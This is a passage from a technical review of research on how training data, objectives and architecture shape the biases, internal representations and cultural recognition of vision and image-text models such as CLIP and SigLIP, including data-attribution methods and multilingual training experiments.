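Sarridis and colleagues also found 11 groups of models that shared a model family, dataset, resolution and patch size but differed in network size. Within these groups, the larger model of a pair scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars figure is uncertain. Four networks of increasing size trained on LAION-2B had worst-group accuracies of 72.8, 48.8, 70.0 and 78.4 per cent, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of size. The 26 comparisons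 used for the average also overlap, because they include every pair of sizes within a group and count the same network again at different resolutions.

Training data can change which tests a model does well on, even when average performance stays almost the same. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M scored 68.0 per cent on ImageNet, and one trained on MetaCLIP's 400 million image-text pairs scored 69.0 per cent. The LAION model was 7 points better on CelebA's worst group (77.4 against 70.3) but 5 points worse on UrbanCars' worst group (66.4 against 71.2).

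Wolfe and colleagues (2024) also reported a link between data scale and social judgments. In their survey of 43 CLIP models, only those trained on the largest dataset showed subtle impressions of people's faces. Training length is again a possible confound.

### Which internal features recur

These surveys all measure what models do with particular pictures and labels. Other studies compare how models arrange pictures internally, so they can include networks without a text encoder.

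*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 models on 22,248 pictures of everyday objects to find which features different networks have in common. Most of the models came from a collection that Conwell and colleagues used in 2024 to compare networks with the brain. Mahner and colleagues cite that work among the evidence that data and objective often matter more than architecture for how well a network matches brain activity and behaviour.

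For each model, they computed how similar every picture was to every other and broke this table into 50 dimensions. A dimension gives each picture a weight of zero or more. One might give high weights to animals and another to red things. They paired the dimensions of each model one-to-one with those of every other model, and defined the universality of dimension *k* in model *m* as

$$U(m,k)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\cos^2\!\big(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\big)$$

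Here $w_{m,k}$ is the list of weights, $\pi(k)$ is the matching dimension in the other model, and $M$ is the number of models. The score is corrected for chance, so 1 means that the dimension reappears in every model and 0 means that it reappears no more than expected by chance. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, well below the practical maximum of about 0.84, which is how closely repeated analyses of the same model agreed.

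The shared dimensions mostly correspond to kinds of object. Human raters could find no common theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones. A dimension's universality had almost no relation to how much it contributed to a model's similarity table, so dimensions specific to one model affect which images it represents as similar about as much as shared dimensions do.

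Mahner and colleagues then averaged each model's 50 scores and looked for groups of models that differed in only one factor.

| What varied | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | No significant difference |
| Training task | 23 identical networks trained on the same images (Taskonomy) | Object and scene recognition highest, simple image-processing tasks lowest |
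| Objective | 9 vision transformers trained on YFCC-15M (SLIP) | CLIP lower than image-only and combined training, but not significantly |
| Data | 7 CLIP ViT-L/14 models | Less variation than in seven models drawn at random |

The Taskonomy comparison is the clearest. With the network and images held fixed, the kind of task explained about 60 per cent of the variation in universality, although all these networks scored low compared with the other models. In the SLIP comparison, the objective explained an estimated 38 per cent of the variation, but with only nine models, the test could neither confirm nor exclude an effect.

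The seven CLIP models learned from WIT, LAION-400M, LAION-2B, DataComp, DFN and two versions of MetaCLIP. The probability of their universality varying so little in a random draw from the 162 models was 0.009. But a random draw could include networks trained to remove noise or estimate depth, so seven models with the same architecture and objective ought to vary less. The result shows that these datasets changed universality little compared with all the other differences in the collection. It doesn't show that the datasets had the same effect. In a separate comparison of four networks, training only on faces gave a universality of 0.056, against 0.102 to 0.106 for varied objects, so a narrow enough dataset can change universality.

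Models with equal universality can also have different profiles. For example, several models might have two dimensions each. In all of them, the first dimension picks out animals, so its universality is 1. The second picks out something different in each model, such as printed words in one and darkness in another, so its universality is 0. Every model then averages 0.5, but one is sensitive to printed words and another to darkness.

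For example, OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 are both among the seven, but OpenCLIP's has a much stronger bias towards the centre of the picture.

Universality also leaves out the text encoder. Two models could arrange a set of paintings in exactly the same way and still classify different ones as political, because each has its own embedding for the word "political".

### Similarity that depends on the pictures

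Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether models that represent one set of images similarly also do so for other sets. They compared 64 models on 23 sets of images, ranging from ordinary photographs to tissue samples. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is in its simplest form the cosine between two models' centred tables of image-to-image similarities.

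Suppose three pairs of models have CKA values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on flowers and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 on satellite images. Each pair's value is 0.2 lower on the satellite images, so the correlation between the two lists is 1. Ciernik and colleagues call this correlation "consistency". They found an average consistency of 0.76 across all pairs of image sets.

Consistency was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and lowest between image-text models and ordinary classifiers. Architecture made little difference. Ciernik and colleagues therefore call the objective a crucial factor, but they acknowledge that objective and data overlap heavily in their sample. Only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, and none had trained on ImageNet. The close resemblance among image-text models could come from the captions, the loss, or the fact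 that their training images all come from the web.

They also found that accurate models don't always have similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models were quite dissimilar, but on datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, accurate models were nearly always similar. Perhaps a varied dataset offers more clues, such as backgrounds, so models can reach the right answer in different ways. An art collection is also varied, so models could represent it differently too.

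### Whether models converge on one representation

If all good models were approaching the same representation, differences between their profiles would fade as the models improved. Huh and colleagues proposed such a convergence in 2024 under the name Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In their view, it extends even to models trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images. Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many belonged to the same items. With *k* neighbours, the overlap for item *i* is

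$$s_i=\frac{|\mathcal N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap \mathcal N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Stronger language models had more overlap with the vision model.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, showed that this test detects only rough agreement. For one pair of models, the average overlap fell from 0.135, or between one and two neighbours in ten, with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. With few candidates, both models may pick the only other car in the collection, but with millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The overlap stayed stable when *k* grew with the collection, so that the neighbours were always the nearest one per cent. The vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

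Researchers agree less about whether the trend continues. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer fit the trend when ability is measured by reasoning benchmarks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the trend persists for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Both teams found much more agreement between two models of the same kind than between a vision model and a language model.

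*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The directions in language models and vision models mostly matched after a single rotation. When the researchers took a word's direction from a language model, rotated it and added it to one region of a picture inside an image-text model, that model named a different object there. This is stronger evidence of shared structure than similar neighbours are, because the transferred direction changed the model's output.

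*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures don't establish that two models represent the same thing, and that the hypothesis needs a criterion for what a representation is about.

The most relevant figures for comparing image models are those for models of the same kind, which shared 35 to 62 per cent of their neighbours even when there were millions of candidates. That is far more than chance, but more than a third of the neighbours still differed. This partial convergence is consistent with Mahner and colleagues' finding that models share object categories and differ in much else. Nearly every model can tell a mask from a landscape, but models may still differ in which masks they group together and how they relate them to politics.

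### Why the surveys name different causes

The studies measured different outcomes in different sets of models, so the conclusions "data matters most", "the objective drives similarity" and "no single factor explains it" do not necessarily conflict.

| Study | Models | Outcome | Main factor reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Sahili and colleagues | Six CLIP models | Uneven labelling of social groups | Data source |
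| Ghate and colleagues | 131 CLIP-style models | Association with pleasantness | Dataset family |
| Sarridis and colleagues | 194 image-text models | Accuracy despite misleading context | Size and curation of data |
| Ciernik and colleagues | 64 classifiers, self-supervised and image-text models | Consistency of similarity across image sets | Objective |
| Mahner and colleagues | 162 vision models | How widely features recur | None alone |

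Even for a single outcome, the choice of models can decide which factor appears most important. Suppose that changing the objective always moves a score by 10 points and changing the dataset always moves it by 5, independently of each other. If half the models use each objective and half use each dataset, the variance due to the objective is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10² = 25 and the variance due to the data is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5² = 6.25, so the objective accounts for 80 per cent of the total. Now suppose that the effects are the same but only 5 per cent of the models use the second objective. The variance due to the objective falls to 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75, and the data account for 57 per cent of the total.

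Nearly all CLIP-style models use a contrastive loss, so a survey restricted to them can hardly show that the objective matters most. The objective varies much more in surveys that include classifiers, depth estimators and image-only models.

### What regression can't separate

Regression can estimate the effect of one ingredient only if that ingredient sometimes changes without the others, and in released models it often doesn't. For example, the public models trained on WebLI are SigLIP models, which use a sigmoid loss. Ghate and colleagues' regression has no term for the loss, so WebLI's coefficient of 0.387 includes any effect of the sigmoid loss, along with anything else peculiar to Google's training.

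Adding a term for the loss wouldn't help if it always changed together with the data. Let *D* be 1 for WebLI models and 0 for others, and let *S* be 1 for sigmoid models and 0 for others. If *D* and *S* are equal for every model in the sample, then

$$\beta_D D+\beta_S S=(\beta_D+\beta_S)D$$

and the results determine only the sum. A total of 0.387 could be all data, or 0.1 from the data and 0.287 from the loss, or 0.6 from the data and −0.213 from the loss.

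The survey by Sarridis and colleagues, which lists average results by dataset and by model family, contains an even plainer case. The figures for the dataset MetaCLIP-5.4B and the model family Perception Encoder (PE) are identical on all three tests, including the standard deviations. The two rows evidently describe the same models, so a survey can't show whether their results come from the data or from the design.

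Sarridis and colleagues' main figure for data curation has a similar weakness. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered and enriched dataset, averaged 78.7 per cent on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1 per cent for models trained on a Common Crawl set of similar size. The paper attributes this 25-point gap to curation alone. But DFNDR-2B comes from the developers of MobileCLIP2, a family of models with its own networks and training method, and that family averaged 80.1 per cent, so the gap may partly reflect the networks and training method.

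Pooling can hide such problems. Ghate and colleagues first tried to estimate a separate coefficient for each dataset and architecture, but the calculation failed to converge, so they grouped the datasets and architectures into families. The LAION family, for example, includes datasets that differ greatly in size and filtering, so its coefficient is an average over the ones developers happened to use.

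Developers' choice of which models to release can also create correlations between ingredients. Suppose they release only models that reach 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. A model trained on a weaker dataset then appears in the sample only if longer training or a larger network made up for the data. Weak data and long training would be correlated among the released models even if developers had paired them at random.

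More models of the same kinds would narrow the error bars without removing these confounds. A few models with unusual combinations of data and loss would be more useful. Running the 26 association tests on Zhai and colleagues' softmax models trained on WebLI and Nezhurina and colleagues' sigmoid models trained on DataComp-1B would help separate the effects of data and loss without any new training.

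## Tracing a difference to training examples and internal features

If a model associates African masks with politics because of its training data, the data should contain that association, and some of the training examples should have caused the model to learn it. Researchers with access to the data can check both without retraining every variant of the model.

### Counting who appears with which words

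Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2026), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in that dataset and compared the counts with the behaviour of models trained on it. They downloaded 375.7 million of its image-caption pairs and used an object detector to draw 277 million boxes around people. An annotator checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5 per cent of them. The team discarded boxes less than 30 pixels on a side, a size at which the software's gender labels no longer reliably matched human ones, and kept 199.9 million.

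Three image-reading language models then sorted 3 million of the boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The team chose 100,000 of the boxes on which the models agreed and used most of them to fine-tune a SigLIP model, which labelled the rest of the dataset. The SigLIP model reproduced 97.2 per cent of the labels the team had held back. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the held-back images were mostly ones on which all three models had agreed. It scored 95 and 90 per cent on two existing collections of labelled photographs.

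A similar classifier assigned people to seven perceived racial or ethnic groups, or to "unclear". On 648 images, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as error consistency does. The two annotators agreed with each other about as often, with a kappa of 0.654. On gender, the classifier never confused men with women, and the disagreements involved the mixed and unclear categories.

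Girrbach and colleagues measured the data's gender bias for a word such as "sailor" by taking the images that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculating the share that showed women. They measured the model's bias for the same word much as Ghate and colleagues measured associations with pleasantness. They subtracted the word's average cosine similarity with pictures of men from its average with pictures of women, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the similarities across all the pictures.

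Across 2,261 words for roles and occupations, a linear fit to the data scores predicted 57 to 71 per cent of the variance in a CLIP model's scores, depending on which pictures the team used. The highest figure came from pictures in LAION-400M. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The team also tested two versions of Stable Diffusion by counting how often the generated person was a woman. The figures for those models were 63 and 64 per cent, although they had trained on parts of LAION-5B.

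These percentages describe only differences between words. If a model exactly doubled every imbalance in its data, the fit would still be 100 per cent, even though half of the model's bias would come from amplification. Shifting every word towards men wouldn't lower the figure either. The fit also doesn't prove that LAION's captions caused the associations, because other web collections probably contain similar ones. A useful control would be to test whether LAION's counts predict the scores of a model trained on WIT or WebLI equally well. If they did, they couldn't explain how the models differ.

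Even so, the result refutes any general claim that these models' unintended tendencies are emergent bias, which Boisnard defines as tendencies that can't be traced to data statistics. Simple counts would have predicted much of what the models learned about gender.

The case of "political" remains open. Part of the variance is still unexplained, and fitting curves instead of straight lines explained only one to three points more. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect links account for some of the rest. For example, one caption might connect a mask with a museum, while others connect museums with disputes over looted art. The counts also predicted less well for a second list of more general words, including adjectives. Such words, like "political", often appear in captions that have nothing to do with people. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the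 words with people who weren't white.

Counting training examples also requires something that a classifier can recognise in a picture. Annotators might never agree on which pictures are political, but they could agree on which ones show masks. An auditor could find the mask photographs in LAION-2B and check whether their captions mention politics or colonialism more often than the captions of other artworks do. That would help explain OpenCLIP's scores. But SigLIP is the model that ranks four of the masks among the most political works, and nobody outside Google can count examples in its training set, WebLI.

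### Can a classifier tell the datasets apart?

Differences in data can explain differences between models only if the datasets differ. To test whether they do, Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which dataset an image came from. They used a million images from each source and tested the network on images it hadn't seen. The table gives its accuracy for some combinations of three sources, where guessing would score 33.3 per cent. CC is the CC12M set of web images.

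| Sources | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Flickr (YFCC), CC, ImageNet | 92.7 |
| Flickr, CC, DataComp | 84.7 |
| CC, DataComp, Wikipedia | 83.6 |
| Flickr, DataComp, LAION | 72.1 |
| Wikipedia, DataComp, LAION | 71.5 |
| ImageNet, DataComp, LAION | 68.2 |
| CC, DataComp, LAION | 62.8 |

Of the 20 possible combinations, 16 scored above 80 per cent. The other four all contain both DataComp and LAION. A classifier that always recognised the third source and guessed between those two would score 66.7 per cent, so the network could barely tell DataComp from LAION. Both datasets come from Common Crawl and were filtered partly with OpenAI's CLIP.

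As a control, Liu and He drew several "datasets" at random from a single source. The network could then succeed only by memorising individual images, and the task soon became intractable as they added more images.

A high score isn't enough to tell which properties of the images the network relies on. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) repeated the exercise on transformed images and identified structure and semantics as key factors. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the classifiers rely mostly on image resolution. The datasets' images originally differed in size, and shrinking them all to 224 pixels leaves faint traces of the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave three trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and each classifier assigned between 746 and 831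 of them to DataComp.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then sorted the images into three clusters by their DINOv2 embeddings, without using source labels. The clusters matched the three sources for 47 per cent of images, whereas a DINOv2 model fine-tuned to identify the source was correct for 86 per cent. They conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than the classifiers' accuracy suggested.

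But datasets can differ greatly in content even when the clustering score is low. Suppose half of one dataset shows people, half of another shows products and half of a third shows landscapes, with the rest of each split equally between the other two subjects. Clustering that separated the subjects perfectly would match only 50 per cent of images to their source, although each subject is twice as common in one dataset as in the others. The actual datasets seem to differ in roughly this way. Among the correctly clustered images, CC's mostly showed people, clothing and interiors, DataComp's showed products, logos and text, and the Flickr images showed streets, vehicles and scenery.

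None of these tests use the captions, and they evaluate one image at a time. Datasets that look alike on these tests can still produce different models, as DataComp and LAION did when Nezhurina and colleagues trained models on each.

### ModelDiff: which examples does a prediction depend on?

Counting describes the data as a whole. To link a prediction to particular training examples, researchers ask how the prediction would change if they removed an example and retrained the model. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to compare two training procedures.

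They start by training many models on random subsets of one dataset and recording each model's output for a test image *x*. A linear regression then predicts the output from which examples were in the subset:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x,S')]\approx\theta_x\cdot\mathbf{1}_{S'}$$

Here *S′* is the subset, and $\mathbf{1}_{S'}$ is a list with a 1 for every training example in the subset and a 0 for every example left out. The list of weights $\theta_x$ is called a datamodel. If a photograph has a weight of 0.3, including it in training raises the predicted output for *x* by 0.3.

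Shah and colleagues compute a datamodel for every test image under each procedure and scale them all to length one. They then remove from the first procedure's datamodel whatever it shares with the second's:

$$\theta^{(1\setminus 2)}=\theta^{(1)}-\big(\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}$$

In a simple example, the test picture shows a spider and there are only two training photographs, one of a spider on a web and one of a spider on bare ground. If the first procedure gives the photographs weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and the second gives them 0 and 1, the remainder is 0.8 and 0, which means that the first procedure relies on the web photograph and the second doesn't.

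Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, then picks out the combinations of training examples that recur in these remainders. For each combination, the researchers look at the test images that depend on it most and guess what feature those images share. To test the guess, they add the feature to other images and measure how much the predictions of models trained with each procedure change.

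| Procedures compared | Feature added | Label | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without random cropping and flipping | Spider web | Spider | +11 and +1 |
| Same | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 and +2 |
| From scratch and pretrained on ImageNet | Yellow patch | Land bird | +12 and −4 |
| Same | Human face | Land bird | −1 and +4 |
| Low and high learning rate (batch size also differed) | Two rectangles | Truck | +7 and +2 |

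Some of these numbers vary within the paper (the spider-web effect also appears as 13 and 15), but the direction is the same each time. Pretraining on ImageNet removed a misleading association with yellow and introduced one with faces. An accuracy score would have shown only that the pretrained models were better. The method found similar groups of images even when Shah and colleagues restricted it to pictures on which both procedures gave the same answer.

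ModelDiff is well suited to isolating the effect of the loss. Both training procedures use the same data, so the data can't cause the difference, and training many models averages out the effect of the random seed. Researchers could apply it to softmax and sigmoid models trained on a small public dataset. It can't compare OpenAI's model with SigLIP, because each weight has to refer to the same training example in both models. It also takes a lot of compute. Shah and colleagues got similar results with a tenth of their models, but even that would be far too many at the size of CLIP.

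### Estimating influence without retraining

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which estimates the effect of an example from a single trained model. The influence of example *i* on an output *V*, as *Concept-TRAK* (2025) writes it, is

$$\mathcal{I}(i,V)=g_V^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

The gradient $g_i$ determines how the model's parameters would move to fit the example better, and $g_V$ indicates which movements would change the output. The matrix *H* describes the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. An example is influential if fitting it moves the parameters in a direction that changes the output.

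For a CLIP ViT-L/14, each gradient contains 428 million numbers and *H* contains about 1.8 × 10¹⁷. Storing the gradients of 400 million training pairs at four bytes per number would take nearly 700 petabytes.

*TRAK* (2023) reduces the storage needed by multiplying every gradient by a random matrix, which shortens the gradient while roughly preserving the products between gradients. With 10,000 numbers per gradient, for example, the 700 petabytes become 16 terabytes. TRAK also averages over several models trained on random subsets, since no method can trace a difference between two seeds to training data that both runs share. *TRAK* tested its estimates by training networks on 100 random halves of a dataset and comparing the predicted outputs with the real ones. It was about as accurate as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. These tests used image classifiers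 and a language model, all much smaller than a large CLIP model.

Ki and Chung designed their method, InfCLIP, for CLIP training and avoid gradients altogether. They estimate influence from embeddings, with a sum of four terms of which this is one:

$$p_{ii}\,p_{tt}\,(x_i\cdot x_t)\,(\bar y_i\cdot\bar y_t),\qquad \bar y_i=y_i-\sum_j p_{ij}\,y_j$$

Here $\bar y_i$ is the bracketed quantity from the softmax update, the part of a caption that distinguishes it from plausible alternatives. The term is large when training pair *i* and target pair *t* are each well matched, show similar things and have captions that are distinctive in the same way. Once the embeddings are extracted, scoring 3 million pairs takes 15 to 31 seconds on one graphics processor. The scores correlate with those of two slower methods, most clearly among the highest-scoring examples.

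The embeddings come from an OpenCLIP model already trained on DataComp. If that model doesn't recognise a kind of mask, the scores will probably be too low for examples that could teach another model to recognise it. The scores also depend on the target. When Ki and Chung selected a fifth of the data using COCO's captioned photographs as the target instead of ImageNet, the retrained model became better at image search, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 14.7 to 10.8 per cent. With the fifteen masks as the target, the same method could list the public training pairs most likely to have shaped a model's response to them.

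Removing a single influential example may have no effect. Ki and Chung chose 1,000 image-caption pairs at random and trained CLIP once without them and once without the examples that most influenced them. The cosine similarity between the images and captions in those 1,000 pairs fell further when the influential examples were removed than when the pairs themselves were. What a model learns about one photograph depends heavily on similar photographs, so an auditor would have to remove whole groups of examples to test an explanation.

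### Features found in only one model

Anyone with a model's weights can examine its internal features, even without access to its training data. But features are hard to compare across separately trained networks, because each network numbers them differently. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* by training one sparse autoencoder on three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet.

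At each training step, the autoencoder takes the final-layer activations of one randomly chosen model *i* and converts them into a code *Z*, in which only a few of 6,144 features are active. From that code it has to reconstruct the activations $A^{(j)}$ of all three models for the same images:

$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-Z^{(i)}D^{(j)}\big\rVert$$

Each model has its own decoder $D^{(j)}$, but all the models share the same features. Each feature therefore has to represent something that helps reconstruct every model's activations, unless it is active in only one model.

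To see which features the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each feature was active in each model. If $p_k^{(i)}$ is model *i*'s share of feature *k*'s activity, the firing entropy is

$$H_k=-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_k^{(i)}\log p_k^{(i)}$$

The score is 1 for a feature that is equally active in all three models and 0 for a feature that is active in only one. More than 1,000 features scored at or near 1. Another group clustered around 0.6, close to the score of 0.63 for a feature that is equally active in two models and absent from the third. Few features scored below 0.2.

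The features that were often active in all three models at once also contributed most to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.89 among the most frequent ones. That seems to conflict with Mahner and colleagues, who found almost no relation between how widely a dimension is shared and how much it contributes. But part of the correlation arises because a feature that is active more often has more chances to coincide across models and also has a higher average activation, which the measure of contribution uses. Joint training also favours shared features, because they reduce the error for three models instead of one.

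The rare features specific to DINOv2 responded to perspective, such as lines converging on a vanishing point, the tilt of a scene or the top face of a box. Some of those specific to SigLIP responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

Such a feature shows that one model's final layer separates certain images in a way that the autoencoder didn't find in the others. The others may still contain the information, spread over several features or in an earlier layer. The features found also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. When Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each model, only 23 per cent of the joint features had a close match in SigLIP's autoencoder, 26 per cent in DINOv2's and 38 per cent in the classifier's.

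Even if a difference were real, its cause would still be unclear. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute DINOv2's representation of perspective to its training method and architecture, but the three models were also trained on different images. SigLIP's response to written names could come from the captions or from training on many images that contain text. The images alone could be enough, because Fan and colleagues' image-only models became much better at reading when trained on such images.

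The same autoencoder would be more informative with better-matched models. Liu and colleagues' retrained CLIP and DINO share their images and network, so a feature specific to one of them could not come from the choice of images. Comparing the seven DataComp models that differ only in their filter would isolate the effect of the data. Both comparisons should include two copies of one model trained with different seeds, to show how many "unique" features appear by chance.

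### From training example to image region

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines influence estimates with a sparse autoencoder. The method, MOSAIC, works on Qwen and Gemma, language models that accept images. Its autoencoder uses the same features for words and image patches, and training encourages each feature to be active in a compact area of the image. On one set of questions about photographs, the average share of patches on which a Qwen feature was active fell from 69 to 12 per cent.

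MOSAIC estimates how much a training example influenced an answer, using an approximation to *H* that treats each layer separately. It then divides that influence among the features active in the example, and among the words and patches where they are active. An auditor could learn that a museum photograph affected an answer and whether the effect came through the mask, the display case or a word in the caption.

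When Yao and colleagues switched off the 256 features that MOSAIC selected as most influential in Gemma, 38.3 per cent of the model's answers changed, compared with 8.3 per cent when they switched off the 256 most active features. The answers therefore depend on the features MOSAIC selects, but this doesn't show that the listed training examples created those features. Establishing that would require removing the examples and retraining the model.

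## Training data from different languages and regions

Some developers have removed billions of training examples based on the language of their captions, then retrained the model. They wanted to know whether the common practice of keeping only English captions makes models worse at recognising images from the rest of the world.

Such experiments can measure whether a model recognises a region's objects, buildings and food, or whether it perceives pictures as people from that region do, for instance by noticing the same details or finding the same painting sad. The first ability doesn't imply the second, since a model could name every mask in Boisnard's set correctly and still describe them all as a European visitor would. Most available tests measure recognition.

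| Test | Material | Task | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | Household items in 63 countries, with each home's income | Name the item | Recognition |
| GeoDE | 40 kinds of object from six world regions | Name the object | Recognition |
| GLDv2 (a subset) | 884 landmarks in 84 countries | Name the landmark | Recognition |
| MaRVL | Concepts chosen by native speakers of five languages | Name the concept | Recognition |
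| Geo-localisation | Pictures from Dollar Street, GeoDE and others | Guess the country or region after a few labelled examples | Recognition of regional appearance |
| CVQA | Pictures and questions from annotators in 28 countries | Answer the question | Recognition and local knowledge |
| ArtELingo | 80,000 artworks with emotion labels from English and Chinese speakers | Name the emotion | Perception |

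### English-only and worldwide data

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP Base models on three versions of WebLI. The first contained only pairs with English captions, the second contained all languages, and the third was the second with its captions machine-translated into English. Comparing the second with the third isolates the effect of caption language. Comparing the first with the third shows what the additional images and captions contribute. Every model trained on 10 billion examples, and the figures below are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

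| | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks (GLDv2) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Objects from six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Concepts from five languages (MaRVL) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| Country, from 25 examples each (GeoDE) | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the caption for a photograph (COCO) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

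Worldwide data helped more with landmarks than with the other three naming tests. The English-only model mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. The English-only models scored two to five points higher on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries. A developer who checked only those two benchmarks would have concluded that dropping the other languages improved the model.

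Pouget and colleagues write that both worldwide versions beat the English one by a significant margin on all four naming tests. But the untranslated version's leads of 0.3 points on household items and 0.2 on GeoDE are within the variation between seeds. The English labels probably account for part of this version's disadvantage. Geo-localisation avoids the labels by training a simple classifier directly on the image embeddings. On that test, the two worldwide versions were level, more than 13 points ahead of the English-only models.

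A set of pictures from many countries isn't necessarily a good test. On XM3600, a set of 3,600 pictures from places where 36 languages are spoken, the three versions' results did not differ significantly in searches with English captions. Pouget and colleagues looked through the pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the non-Western ones. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 showed cars.

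### The order of training

Pouget and colleagues also trained models on both the English and the translated worldwide data, varying the proportions and the order. Each cell gives accuracy on landmarks, then on ImageNet.

| English to worldwide | Mixed throughout | English first | Worldwide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 46.4 / 70.3 | 46.2 / 68.5 | 44.8 / 70.9 |
| 1 to 1 | 48.3 / 69.7 | 48.3 / 68.1 | 45.3 / 70.7 |
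| 1 to 5 | 49.7 / 68.9 | 49.8 / 67.9 | 45.9 / 70.3 |

In the middle row, all three models trained on equal amounts of the two datasets. The model that finished on worldwide data was three points better on landmarks than the one that finished on English data, and 2.5 points worse on ImageNet. The order of the training data can therefore change what a model recognizes well, even when the mix of data stays the same.

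Models trained on worldwide data first and on English data for the last sixth of the run matched the English-only models on ImageNet and beat them by two points on landmarks. Pouget and colleagues recommend this order and argue that a model that starts on English data can't catch up later on the culturally diverse tests. The landmark figures don't support that argument, because a model trained on English data for the first two thirds of the run and worldwide data for the rest reached 49.2 per cent, about the same as the models trained on worldwide data throughout. It did lose accuracy on ImageNet. Mixing the two datasets from the start worked about as well as either order or better, but it requires training a new model.

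### Objects missing from the data

A model can hardly name a landmark that its training data never showed or never named. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for this. Chuang, Li and colleagues trained a large softmax CLIP model (ViT-H/14) on the English part of a worldwide collection, on the non-English part, and on both.

| Training data | Examples seen | ImageNet | Landmarks | Household items | Objects from six regions |
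|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4 | 52.8 | 37.2 | 93.4 |
| Non-English | 17 billion | 71.4 | 68.6 | 35.7 | 91.7 |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 65.8 | 37.2 | 94.3 |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 69.0 | 37.9 | 93.4 |

With the number of examples held at 13 billion, worldwide data raised accuracy by 13 points on landmarks and about a point on GeoDE, but left it unchanged on household items. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore in landmarks, although Chuang and colleagues describe it as significantly better performance on cultural diversity. Landmarks have their own names, which are most likely to appear in local captions.

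The last row shows why worldwide data had lowered accuracy on ImageNet. English makes up 44 per cent of the collection, so 13 billion worldwide training examples include fewer than 6 billion English ones. Extending training to 29 billion examples raised the English count to about 13 billion, and the larger network then scored higher than its English-only counterpart. A ViT-L/14, the size of OpenAI's largest CLIP, still scored lower after the longer worldwide run than after the English run (78.8 against 79.5), so the effect of the data depends on the size of the network.

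The result also depends on how developers balance the languages. MetaCLIP balances its data by limiting the number of captions per concept. A limit suited to English is too high for a language with far fewer pages, because common concepts never reach it and take up too much of the data, leaving too little for rare ones. Chuang and colleagues set a separate limit for each language so that rare concepts supply about 6 per cent of the matches in every language. Replacing the English limit with these separate limits raised a smaller model's ImageNet accuracy from 61.1 to 64.7 per cent.

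A larger dataset can also supply objects that a smaller one lacks. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, in all languages and without quality filtering. Each model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so training went through the smallest dataset 100 times and the largest once.

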